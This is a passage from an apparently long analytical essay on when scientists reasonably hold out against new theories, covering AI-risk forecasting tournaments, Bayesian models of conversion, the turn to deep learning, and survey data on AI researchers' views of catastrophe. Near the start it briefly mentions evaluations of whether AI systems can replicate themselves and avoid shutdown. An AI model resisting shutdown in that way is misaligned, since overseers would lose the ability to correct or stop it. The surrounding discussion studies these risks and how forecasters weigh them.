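The most informative question for each group, among those that would be settled by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate if the alignment researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mainly treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, but people who simply follow their peers could give the same answers.

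The evaluation question, about replication and avoiding shutdown, was the best at bringing the two sides together. The researchers illustrated its typical effect with a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9 per cent. The gap between them would grow from about 23 points to 30 if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, and shrink to 19 if they didn't. On average, the pair could expect to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

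### What failure to converge shows

Two months of debate may have produced too little evidence. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study read results from experiments that directly tested the effect in question, some with thousands of participants, whereas the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments about the next 77 years. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, breaks the competing positions down into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Evaluating today's models can settle some factual premises, but it has less bearing on causal ones, such as the claim that a much more capable system would seek power.

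The two sides also started so far apart that strong evidence could widen the gap. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent is giving odds of 1 to 999, and a concerned participant at 25 per cent is giving odds of 1 to 3. Evidence ten times likelier in a dangerous world than in a safe one would raise their estimates to about 1 per cent and 77 per cent. Evidence ten times likelier in a safe world would lower them to about 0.01 per cent and 3 per cent. The gap would look wider in the first case and narrower in the second, even though both people had responded correctly each time. A consistent sceptic at 0.1 per cent also could not expect to move much. She can give at most a 10 per cent chance to ever reaching 1 per cent, since otherwise her estimate should already be higher.

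These starting points came from different views of how the world works. Sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been, whereas the concerned pointed to the many species that humans had driven extinct. The groups were closer about the distant future. Sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent to a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40 per cent. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

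Some evidence on timing has arrived. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to results AI achieved on several benchmarks.

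After such a miss, a sceptic who relied on slow progress should revise her estimate, but one who relied mainly on the difficulty of killing everyone has less reason to. Many sceptics had said in advance that progress in mathematics or coding would hardly affect their view. The concerned face a similar test over policy. One of them had lowered an estimate partly because the European Union and the United States seemed likely to regulate AI enough to meaningfully reduce the risk. The EU has since passed its AI Act, but the United States has no comparable federal law, which is a reason to raise the estimate again.

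The participants may still have been stubborn, since the organisers chose people who could defend their side well, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. With only 22 participants, the project also can't show how sceptics or concerned people behave in general. But failing to agree is poor evidence of entrenchment on either side. A better test is whether people respond to events as they said they would. McDiarmid checked his psychologists this way, and the AI participants' forecasts make it possible to repeat the test. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, a typical sceptic should put the risk at about 1 per cent, and one who still puts it at 0.1 per cent will need to explain why. If they find nothing, the concerned participants should have lowered their estimates, though by their own forecasts only by about two percentage points.

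## When is it reasonable for a scientist to hold out?

A scientist who keeps a theory after most colleagues have dropped it may be entrenched, but several philosophers have argued that science needs people who do this. Their arguments are better reasons to work on an unpopular theory than to believe it.

### The case for resistance

Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), quoted Planck's sentence about opponents dying but rejected the usual lesson, that scientists are too human to admit a mistake. Research in a field normally depends on what he called a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. Every paradigm leaves some problems unsolved, and scientists treat these as puzzles that it will eventually solve. Without that confidence, they would abandon each theory at the first difficulty, and nobody would push one far enough to find out where it fails.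 He concluded that lifelong resistance "is not a violation of scientific standards". Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that critics who took Kuhn to be praising dogmatism misread him, and that scientists have good grounds for the commitment he described.

New theories also tend to start out weak. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and Lavoisier's first version of the oxygen theory could not account for the many new gases that chemists were discovering, as Priestley pointed out. Kuhn thought that the earliest supporters of a new theory had to act partly on faith, so at that stage the hold-outs may have the stronger arguments. But he expected only a few older scientists to resist indefinitely and arguments of one kind or another to persuade most of the rest, so he did not think that fields change only through deaths.

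Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, defended this kind of resistance even though he had suffered from it. In 1914 he proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas collects on a solid surface. He held that the surface attracts gas molecules from some distance, so they can pile up in a thick layer. Most chemists thought no known force could do this, and preferred Irving Langmuir's theory of a layer one molecule deep. Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber heard Polanyi present his theory in Berlin and rejected it. In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the kind of attraction Polanyi needed, but chemists went on neglecting the theory for years. In 1963 Polanyi said the mistake had been unavoidable, because scientists meet far more odd results than they can check and so have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is probably wrong.

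The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when a scientist may keep a theory that faces contrary evidence. On his account, scientists protect a theory's central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. This is legitimate if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and a sign of decline if they only explain away failures. In 1815, William Prout proposed that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, and his supporters blamed impure samples. A century later, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a declining theory, provided they admitted its poor record.

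Paul Feyerabend replied that this rule forbids nothing. If Prout's idea could recover after a hundred years, a scientist who has waited ten can always justify waiting longer. Feyerabend welcomed this result because he thought theories need time to develop and rivals expose weaknesses in the accepted view. But anyone who wants to distinguish persistence from entrenchment needs to answer his objection.

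Philip Kitcher treated the problem as one of dividing labour. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a lecture on such work, summarises his claim that self-interested scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than pure truth-seekers would. Suppose that ten chemists can choose between two approaches, and that n chemists have a 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of making the first work and a 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of making the second work. If all ten choose the first, their chance of success is about 80 per cent. If seven choose the first and three choose the second, the chance that at least one approach works is about 87 per cent, assuming that the two are independent.

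Chemists seeking fame would reach this split on their own if everyone who worked on a successful approach shared the credit equally. With ten chemists on the first approach, each can expect a credit of 0.08, while someone working alone on the second can expect 0.2. Chemists would keep moving to the second approach until it had three, when nobody could gain by switching.

The same reasoning applies when the old theory is the less promising approach. A few scientists should keep working on it. They can think the new theory is probably right and still see that the old one deserves some attention.

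### Why fair-minded people convert at different times

A hold-out may also still believe the old theory and be reasoning correctly. Suppose a veteran gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the old theory, while a newcomer gives 1 to 1. Both then see the results of a series of independent experiments, each result three times as likely if the new theory is true as if the old one is. By Bayes' rule, both should divide their odds on the old theory by three after each result.

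| Results so far | Veteran's odds (old to new) | Newcomer's odds (old to new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 27 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 81 |

The newcomer is 90 per cent sure of the new theory after two results and the veteran after four. If a result arrives every five years, the veteran accepts the theory ten years after the newcomer, and may die before then. Neither has made a mistake, so late acceptance does not prove bias.

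The delay depends on the strength of the evidence. If the veteran's starting odds are R times the newcomer's and each result favours the new theory by a factor of L, the veteran needs

ln R / ln L

more results to reach the same view. With R = 9 and L = 3, that is two. If each result favoured the new theory by a factor of only 1.2, the veteran would need about twelve more results than the newcomer. If one result favoured it by a factor of 1,000, both would be at least 99 per cent sure at once. This may be part of the reason why geologists of all ages accepted plate tectonics so quickly after 1966.

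A biased veteran could convert on the same date as a fair one. Suppose the biased veteran starts at odds of 9 to 1 against the new theory but discounts unwelcome results, so that each one shifts the odds by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3) instead of 3. This veteran needs eight results to become 90 per cent sure of the new theory, and so does a fair-minded colleague who starts at 729 to 1 against it. Only someone who had asked both for their odds along the way could tell them apart, by seeing that each result shifted the colleague's odds by a factor of 3 and the veteran's by only 1.7. McDiarmid's before-and-after surveys of psychologists made that kind of check possible.

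A scientist can update correctly from an unreasonable starting point. If two earlier experiments each favoured the old theory by a factor of 3, the veteran's odds of 9 to 1 are justified, and a newcomer who starts at 1 to 1, unaware of those experiments, will abandon the old theory too quickly. If the veteran's odds come from having built a career on the old theory, they reflect entrenchment. People can also disagree about how strongly a result counts. Kuhn notes that Lavoisier saw evidence against phlogiston where Priestley saw a puzzle that the phlogiston theory had solved.

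### Can stubbornness help a field?

Scientists can go wrong by abandoning a theory too quickly. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then gave up the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about thirty years later, and won a Nobel Prize for their work in 2005. It was sensible to trust Palmer's careful study, but the field might have found the mistake sooner if some researchers had been more stubborn.

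Kevin Zollman used this episode to motivate a model he published in 2010. Simulated researchers choose repeatedly between two methods, one of which succeeds very slightly more often. Each uses the method that currently looks better to her, then updates her estimates using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. If an unlucky run of results makes everyone drop the better method, nobody collects more data on it, and they may never discover the mistake.

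Stubbornness guards against this. Suppose that method A is known to work 45 per cent of the time, and two researchers both estimate that method B works half the time. The first researcher's estimate counts as much as 4 past trials, and the second's as much as 400. They then see B succeed in 40 of 100 new trials. The first researcher's estimate falls to (2 + 40) / 104, or about 40 per cent, so she switches to A. The second's falls to (200 + 40) / 500, or 48 per cent, so she keeps using B and producing data about it.

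Zollman found that limiting communication has a similar effect, because fewer people see any one misleading result. But when researchers were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field benefits from disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends.

The benefit depends heavily on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the two methods' success rates differed by only 0.001, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. Over 1,000 trials, chance typically shifts the observed success rate by about 0.016, so the better method would do worse than its rival's average in nearly half of all rounds. Reducing the typical chance error to the size of the difference between the methods takes about 250,000 trials, but would take only 25 if the difference were 0.1.

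Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran an earlier version of the model with many other settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise it only slowed learning. They didn't test stubbornness, but it guards against the same danger as sparse communication does and probably helps in the same narrow range of cases. They also think such models can only draw attention to something that might happen in real communities.

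Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, which simulates researchers who tend to disregard evidence against what they already believe. A moderate bias often helped the group, while a stronger one could harm it. In a follow-up chapter, *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (2026), they attribute the benefit to slower learning.

All these models assume that evidence about a method comes only from the people who use it. That assumption fits medical treatments and laboratory techniques fairly well, but continental drift less well. The oceanographers who measured the magnetism of the sea floor produced evidence that bore on both theories, whichever they believed. In such a field stubborn people contribute less, because the evidence doesn't depend on them.

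### When replacement doesn't help

Stubborn scientists do more damage if they also choose their successors. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, modelled a field with a better theory and a worse one, in which tenured scientists never change their minds. They train students who share their views, and they slightly favour job candidates who agree with them. Let α be the chance that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to a follower of the better theory, β the chance that an unbiased evaluator grants it to a follower of the worse one, and ε the strength of the bias. If σ is the share of tenured scientists who hold the better theory, that share grows only when

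1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ > 0.

Suppose that unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 50 per cent of candidates who hold the better theory and 45 per cent of those who hold the worse one, and that the bias is 10 per cent. The tipping point is then about 24 per cent of tenured scientists. If only 10 per cent of them hold the better theory, its followers get tenure 46 per cent of the time and followers of the worse theory nearly 49 per cent, so the better theory dies out. If 30 per cent hold it, its followers get tenure more often and it takes over. Without bias, it would take over from any starting point, though slowly.

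Better tests also remove the trap. If unbiased evaluators gave tenure to only 40 per cent of candidates who held the worse theory, the better theory would always win despite the same bias. Akerlof and Michaillat call a field's ability to reject followers of the worse theory its "power", and they argue that a field can lack it either because good tests don't exist or because evaluators ignore them when deciding promotions.

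Their medical cases are of the second kind. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days died 76 per cent more often than those bled later. A leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile reported that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than simpler surgery. Surgeons still used it in 86 per cent of breast cancer operations in 1968. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's result in 1981.

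These histories illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody measured how biased the promotions were. Akerlof and Michaillat's example from astronomy can be explained without bias. Few astronomers accepted Copernicus's system before Galileo's telescope observations, which began in 1609, and many did so soon afterwards. The system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, so astronomers had good reason to wait.

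The assumption that nobody converts is also too strong. Akerlof and Michaillat credit Kuhn with the view that a new paradigm spreads by attracting newly trained scientists, not by converting established ones, but Kuhn wrote that most scientists can be persuaded. Most of the British scientists who accepted evolution by 1869 had begun their careers before Darwin published. If enough tenured scientists respond to evidence, a false theory can lose its majority even when promotion is biased.

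Martins (2009), in *Social Effects in Science*, reached a conclusion closer to Planck's. He simulated 1,024 scientists on a square grid, each of whom could see which theory four neighbours preferred. Every time a scientist looked at a neighbour, her opinion moved one step towards the theory that neighbour preferred. Some scientists also did experiments, which always favoured the better theory. When nobody died, scientists in like-minded clusters reinforced one another's opinions until they were too strong to change. When Martins let scientists die at random and replaced them with newcomers who had weak opinions, the better theory could spread from 1 per cent support to nearly everyone.

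It spread only if experimenters gave enough weight to their own results. Let ρ be the share of an experimenter's influences that comes from experiments. An experimenter with one neighbour in favour of the better theory and three against it drifts towards it when

ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − 3)/4 > 0,

which means that ρ must exceed one third. Below that level the better theory never took over, and in several runs its few supporters gave it up.

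Scientists in Martins's model become stubborn partly because they count the same evidence many times. Each time a scientist checks a neighbour's opinion, it shifts her own, even if the neighbour has learned nothing new. Deaths help by removing this false confidence. Martins also assumed that experiments are never misleading, so his model leaves out the risk of misleading results, which is what makes stubbornness useful in Zollman's model.

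The two models of replacement differ mainly in their newcomers. Martins's newcomers lean towards the majority view, but a single observation can change their minds. Akerlof and Michaillat's newcomers have already adopted their teachers' theory for life, and established scientists decide which of them stay. Planck's account depends on the young learning the new idea from the beginning, which can't happen if its opponents do the teaching and hiring.

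### Signs of entrenchment

Polanyi and Priestley both held out against nearly everyone in their fields, and Polanyi turned out to be largely right. His theory is still used to describe how porous materials take up gas, although Langmuir's works better for single layers. The neural network researchers who carried on after most of the AI field had lost interest were also right. We can learn little from such memorable cases about how often hold-outs are right, because few people record those who persisted with ideas that never worked. The cases are more useful for seeing how a reasonable hold-out behaves.

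Polanyi's theory made risky predictions, ones likely to fail if the theory was false. He held that temperature does not affect the attraction between surface and gas, so he could use measurements at one temperature to calculate how much gas a surface would hold at another. Predictions that rival theories share don't help scientists choose between them, but a surprising prediction that succeeds can convert opponents. Siméon Poisson, who at first opposed the wave theory of light, showed that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. Kuhn writes that French resistance to the theory collapsed when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated the spot.

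Priestley had good arguments at first. The burning of hydrogen seemed to support phlogiston until chemists worked out what water is made of. He also pointed out that Lavoisier's followers could not explain a flammable gas he had made from charcoal. In 1801 William Cruickshank showed that this gas, carbon monoxide, is a compound of carbon and oxygen. Priestley still believed in phlogiston when he died in 1804. By then chemists had answered his main objections, and he was defending the theory without using it to predict anything new.

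Kuhn thought Priestley was unreasonable to resist for as long as he did, but could find no point at which resistance became illogical. Akerlof and Michaillat report that Kuhn judged Priestley to have "ceased to be a scientist". Kuhn's remark was milder. He wrote that, at most, a historian might wish to say this of anyone who keeps resisting after the whole profession has converted.

Bayes' rule gives no cut-off date either, but it does show how much initial confidence holding out requires. Someone who is still undecided after ten independent results, each favouring the new theory by a factor of 3, must have started with odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, against it, or else discounted the results. Such a person should be able to explain where that much confidence came from, or what was wrong with the experiments.

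Hold-outs can answer Feyerabend's question about waiting one more year by saying in advance what would make them give up, as Koch did with his bet on consciousness. The breast cancer surgeons instead fought the randomised trial. They had some reason to doubt Crile's figures, because his patients had not been randomly assigned to treatments, but a trial was the way to settle that doubt. People who ask for better evidence and then try to stop anyone from collecting it are probably entrenched.

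Whether holding out is reasonable also depends on whether the scientist gives contrary results any weight. A fair-minded veteran might favour the old theory at 9 to 1 before an experiment and 3 to 1 after it, and admit the change. Someone whose confidence never falls, whatever the experiments show, is treating every unwelcome result as worthless. Lakatos asked for much the same thing when he demanded that scientists admit a theory's poor record. Polanyi met a version of this demand when he conceded that his critics had judged sensibly by what they knew, but only after physicists had accepted the forces his theory needed.

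Passing or failing these tests doesn't establish whether a scientist is right, since even a dogmatist can be right by luck. Early converts to a new theory can fail them too. Polywater's enthusiasts made a bold claim, but those who kept explaining away evidence of contamination were as entrenched as the defenders of phlogiston, even though their theory was only a few years old.

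## Did AI research change by replacing its old guard?

AI researchers turned to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in the years around 2012. In computer vision the change took about two years, far too little time for deaths or retirements to explain it. Across machine learning, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers than those who moved away from theirs, but their papers received fewer citations each. The field also grew so much that newcomers came to outnumber the researchers already there.

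### How neural networks lost and won

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of those connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do.

The simplest example takes a few lines. A perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, switches on when

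w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. Suppose we want it to switch on when exactly one input is 1. It must stay off when both are 0, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t, and the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1.

An extra layer of units solves the problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert doubted that extending the perceptron would be productive. In the standard history, their proofs showed that researchers had to abandon the whole approach. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that researchers could read the proofs in several ways. He says the most pessimistic reading became official because symbolic AI, the rival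 attempt to build intelligence from explicit rules, was gaining money, institutions and authority. Researchers rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) remarked that the standard version cast him in a romantic story about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

If Olazaran is right, the episode has more to do with power than with age. Rosenblatt and Minsky were born within a year of each other. Rosenblatt died in 1971, at 43, while Minsky and Papert both lived until 2016, long enough to see neural networks succeed. But power can't be the whole explanation for the decline, because the lack of a training method was a real defect that gave people a reason to leave the field regardless of who controlled the grants.

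Backpropagation trains a neural network by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting all of them at once. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to make it popular in 1986, told Ford (2018), in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that its supporters oversold it. He said most machine learning researchers lost interest in the early 1990s, when a newer technique, the support vector machine, did better on small sets of data and needed less fiddling. According to Hinton, people in computer vision thought neural networks were crazy until 2012, and referees rejected papers by Yann LeCun, another neural network researcher, even when his systems outperformed the best alternatives on particular problems.

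In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Hinton told Ford that within two years the vision researchers had "all switched". Speech researchers had begun to switch earlier, after students from Toronto took a better speech recogniser to IBM, Microsoft and Google from 2009 onwards.

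Hinton took part in the dispute, and "all" is probably an exaggeration. But if careers last 35 years, normal turnover replaces only about 6 per cent of a field in two years. A switch even half as complete as he remembers must have come mostly from researchers changing their minds.

His account also makes some of the earlier resistance look like entrenchment. A referee is not weighing evidence if he rejects a system that beats his own because he thinks it is the wrong kind of system. Doubts about neural networks as a whole were more reasonable, because by 1995 support vector machines were beating them at reading handwritten digits, which had been their showpiece. Ford credits the later reversal to decades of growth in computing power and to much larger datasets, neither of which a sceptic in 1995 could have examined.

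### Veterans on the winning side

In Planck's account, older scientists oppose a new idea and a younger generation grows up with it. But in 2012 the three best-known advocates of neural networks were already 64 (Hinton), 52 (LeCun) and 48 (Yoshua Bengio). (They have since divided over AI catastrophe risk.) Their idea was also old. MIT Technology Review (2017) pointed out that almost every recent advance in AI depended on a breakthrough from three decades earlier. In 1995, an observer could easily have taken the three for an old guard, clinging to a 1980s method after something better had come along.

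Hinton defended this kind of persistence after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), he advises people not to give up on a belief "until you understand why that belief is wrong". The rule served him well, but Priestley could have followed it too and still defended phlogiston until he died. A better defence of the neural network hold-outs is that they kept producing systems that worked, such as LeCun's digit reader.

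They were also less isolated than is commonly said. Ford writes that a very small group kept the technology alive for about twenty years. Hinton told him this was true of AI but not of psychology, where many people stayed interested.

Some pioneers of neural network research were already established academics, as were some of the first supporters of continental drift. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) surveyed more than 700 neural network researchers. They compared pioneers who had entered the field as students, pioneers who already held academic posts, and people who joined once the field was respectable. The survey covered people who were in the field when it was thriving again, so it probably missed pioneers who had given up.

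A survey of entrants alone also cannot show whether the young were more willing to enter. If 40 per cent of the pioneers were students, that would suggest the young were more open only if students made up a smaller share, say 20 per cent, of the people who could have joined.

### Following 5,359 researchers through the change

The best evidence on the later turn to deep learning comes from Bao, Lu and Li (2026). *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* tracks 5,359 scientists who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. It covers their papers at both conferences from 2003 to 2022. On average, the scientists had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off.

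Bao and colleagues measured persistence, meaning how closely a scientist's papers in a given year resembled that scientist's earlier ones. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. They then compared each year's papers with equal-sized random samples of the earlier ones and averaged 1,000 such comparisons into a score from 0 to 100. The average score was about 41. Applying deep learning to a problem previously studied with other methods would lower a scientist's score, so the measure reflects changes of method as well as topic.

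They measured output by papers per year, and impact by how a paper's citations ranked among papers from the same conference and year. Their regressions compared each scientist's output and impact across years, adjusting for the calendar year, the scientist's previous results and the coauthors.

Before 2013, persistence had no measurable relation to citations, but a score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.23 more papers a year. Afterwards, the same difference was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The table shows results for the later period, relative to scientists who scored between 30 and 40. The last column multiplies papers by their citation rank, expressed as a fraction.

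| Persistence score | Citation rank (percentile points) | Papers a year | Papers × citation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +2.9 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| 20–30 | +1.4 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| 40–50 | −1.8 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.54 | +0.22 |
| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.81 | +0.72 |

Bao and colleagues call the lower citation rank a "rigidity penalty", but it applies per paper. Scientists who stayed close to their old work did better on the measure in the last column, which combines quantity and citations. Most scientists neither stayed close to their old work nor moved far from it, and about 60 per cent of the yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50.

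The figures for output may be too large. Two sets of papers tend to resemble each other more as the sets grow, because the peculiarities of single papers average out. Matching the sizes of the two sets doesn't fix this, because a scientist with eight papers in a year may still be compared on sets of eight, and a scientist with one paper on sets of one. Scientists could therefore look more persistent in prolific years even if nothing about their research had changed. When Bao and colleagues tried two other measures of persistence, the link with output was three times as strong under one as under the other, while the citation penalty was similar under both.

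### Who was slow to move

Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists adapted more slowly. Output mattered much more than reputation. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3.2 points higher, while moving from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking was associated with an increase of only about 1.5 points. Scientists in large teams, or with coauthors they had often worked with before, also changed less.

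These estimates pool all twenty years, so they describe a general habit rather than a reaction to deep learning in particular. They also compare a scientist's busier years with the same scientist's quieter ones, so they are not direct evidence that prolific people resisted deep learning more than others did.

A productive scientist who keeps using familiar methods is not necessarily stubborn, because she would lose more papers by retraining than a colleague who publishes little would. Bao and colleagues make the same point, and they did not ask scientists for their views on neural networks. Age explains little, since impact was almost unrelated to career length and output rose only slightly with it.

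### Does the penalty hold up?

The impact estimate is based on 2,739 scientists, because a persistence score requires papers in more than one year. Bao and colleagues tested the estimate in several ways.

More and less persistent scientists were not diverging before 2013, and the penalty for persistence stayed close to zero until 2015. It then grew, reaching 2.8 percentile points for each 10 points of persistence in 2022. Only the 2022 estimate clearly differs from the 2012 baseline, so gradual growth is plausible but not firmly established.

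Topics going out of fashion seem to explain only a small part of the penalty for persistent scientists. It shrank by about a fifth when the researchers ranked each paper only against others on the same topic in the same year. Most of it also remained when they included papers from ICLR, a deep learning conference that LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013.

The people who dropped out are harder to account for. The penalty would be slightly larger if they had continued at their earlier level, and it would vanish if none of them had had any impact. Bao and colleagues consider the second assumption extreme, with good reason, because other researchers kept citing the leavers' old papers, though less than those of the people who stayed.

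The weakest result comes from a different design, a comparison of 926 matched pairs of scientists who appeared similar before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Because this design gives each person one label for the whole decade, it could easily miss a modest effect, but the result doesn't confirm one either.

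Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They can't tell whether persistent scientists wrote worse papers or whether referees and readers had come to prefer deep learning. They also warn that the case is unusual, because industry sped up the change and machine learning researchers publish through fast annual conferences. Persistent scientists might fare better in a field that relies on journals and reviews papers over several years.

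### Who left and who arrived

In 2012, 1,398 of these scientists published at the two conferences. The number fell to 588 by 2015 and was 841 in 2022. Part of the fall follows from how the researchers defined the group. Students who published once in 2012 and then took jobs elsewhere count as departures, and the group excludes students who first published in 2013.

Scientists who published less were much more likely to leave, and those with shorter careers were somewhat more likely to. Persistence before 2013 made no detectable difference. If deep learning pushed people out, it mostly pushed out junior people with few papers rather than the old guard, which is the reverse of what Planck described.

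Some established insiders were among the first to move. Only 65 of the 5,359 scientists submitted work to ICLR in its first year, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the submissions and 77 per cent of the accepted papers. Over the next decade, the topics at older conferences became steadily more like ICLR's.

Bao and colleagues contrast their results with the star-death study, in which outsiders moved into a subfield after its leading scientist died. They argue that in machine learning the shift itself made room for others, because it devalued the expertise that gave established scientists their advantage while those scientists were still working. This is plausible, but their data support a narrower version. Everyone in the study had published at these conferences before 2013, so any gains they measured went to people already in the field.

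Newcomers do not seem to have arrived in a sudden wave, since the share of authors who were new to the two conferences was no higher just after 2013 than in earlier or later years. But the conferences were expanding, and by 2022 NeurIPS alone accepted more than 2,600 papers a year. The 841 remaining members of the original group can only have been a small minority of authors. Even if all of them had converted to deep learning, most deep learning papers there would have come from people who arrived later. This is replacement through growth, which does not require established scientists to leave. Nobody has yet measured how much of the change in opinion came from replacement and how much from conversion.

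### Hinton on funerals

In September 2017 Hinton applied to himself the saying that science progresses one funeral at a time, which he credited to Planck. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces his remarks from the news site Axios. Asked about backpropagation, he said his view was to throw it all away and start again. He added that the future depends on a graduate student who is "deeply suspicious of everything I have said".

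A year later he told Ford that the report had left out the context. He had been talking about how the brain works, and had meant that if the brain does not use backpropagation, whatever it does use might be worth trying in machines. He said it "would be crazy" to stop using backpropagation.

The saying also fits his own experience badly, since by his account the vision researchers who had dismissed neural networks changed their minds within two years of seeing a better result. It remains untested as a forecast about his own ideas, because developers still train the leading AI systems with backpropagation.

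## Do age and seniority predict what AI researchers think about catastrophe?

Seniority predicts AI researchers' views on catastrophe only weakly. In a large 2023 survey, people with at least 20 years in their field were about 10 percentage points less likely than respondents overall to see a serious chance of disaster, while the most cited researchers gave answers close to everyone else's. The field has grown so fast that most of its members have probably joined since 2016, but forecasts of when AI will outdo humans hardly changed until after 2022.

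### Seniority in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The figures on seniority come from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The project listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences and one journal, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and offered $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of the working addresses.

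One question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point and give probabilities for its long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. The table shows how many people in each group gave that outcome at least 5 per cent.

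| Group | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" | Difference from all respondents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% | – |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% | +4.5 |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% | +1.2 |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% | −1.5 |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% | +1.0 |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% | +0.7 |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% | −3.1 |
| 5 or more years in field | 54.4% | −3.4 |
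| 10 or more years in field | 51.4% | −6.4 |
| 20 or more years in field | 48.0% | −9.8 |

AI Impacts concluded that seniority had little effect. That is a fair reading of the figures for citations and PhD dates, but concern falls steadily with years in the field. The gap between newcomers and veterans must also be wider than the table shows, because its groups overlap: anyone with 20 years' experience is also counted in the group with at least five. If 60 per cent of respondents had been in the field for five years or more, about 63 per cent of those with less experience would have given a chance of at least 5 per cent, 15 points more than the veterans.

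The table doesn't include the group sizes, so it's unclear how much of this is due to chance. If there were 100 veterans, the margin of error on their figure would be about 10 points either way, and the difference from the average could easily be due to chance. If there were 250, the margin would be about 6 points, and the difference would probably be real.

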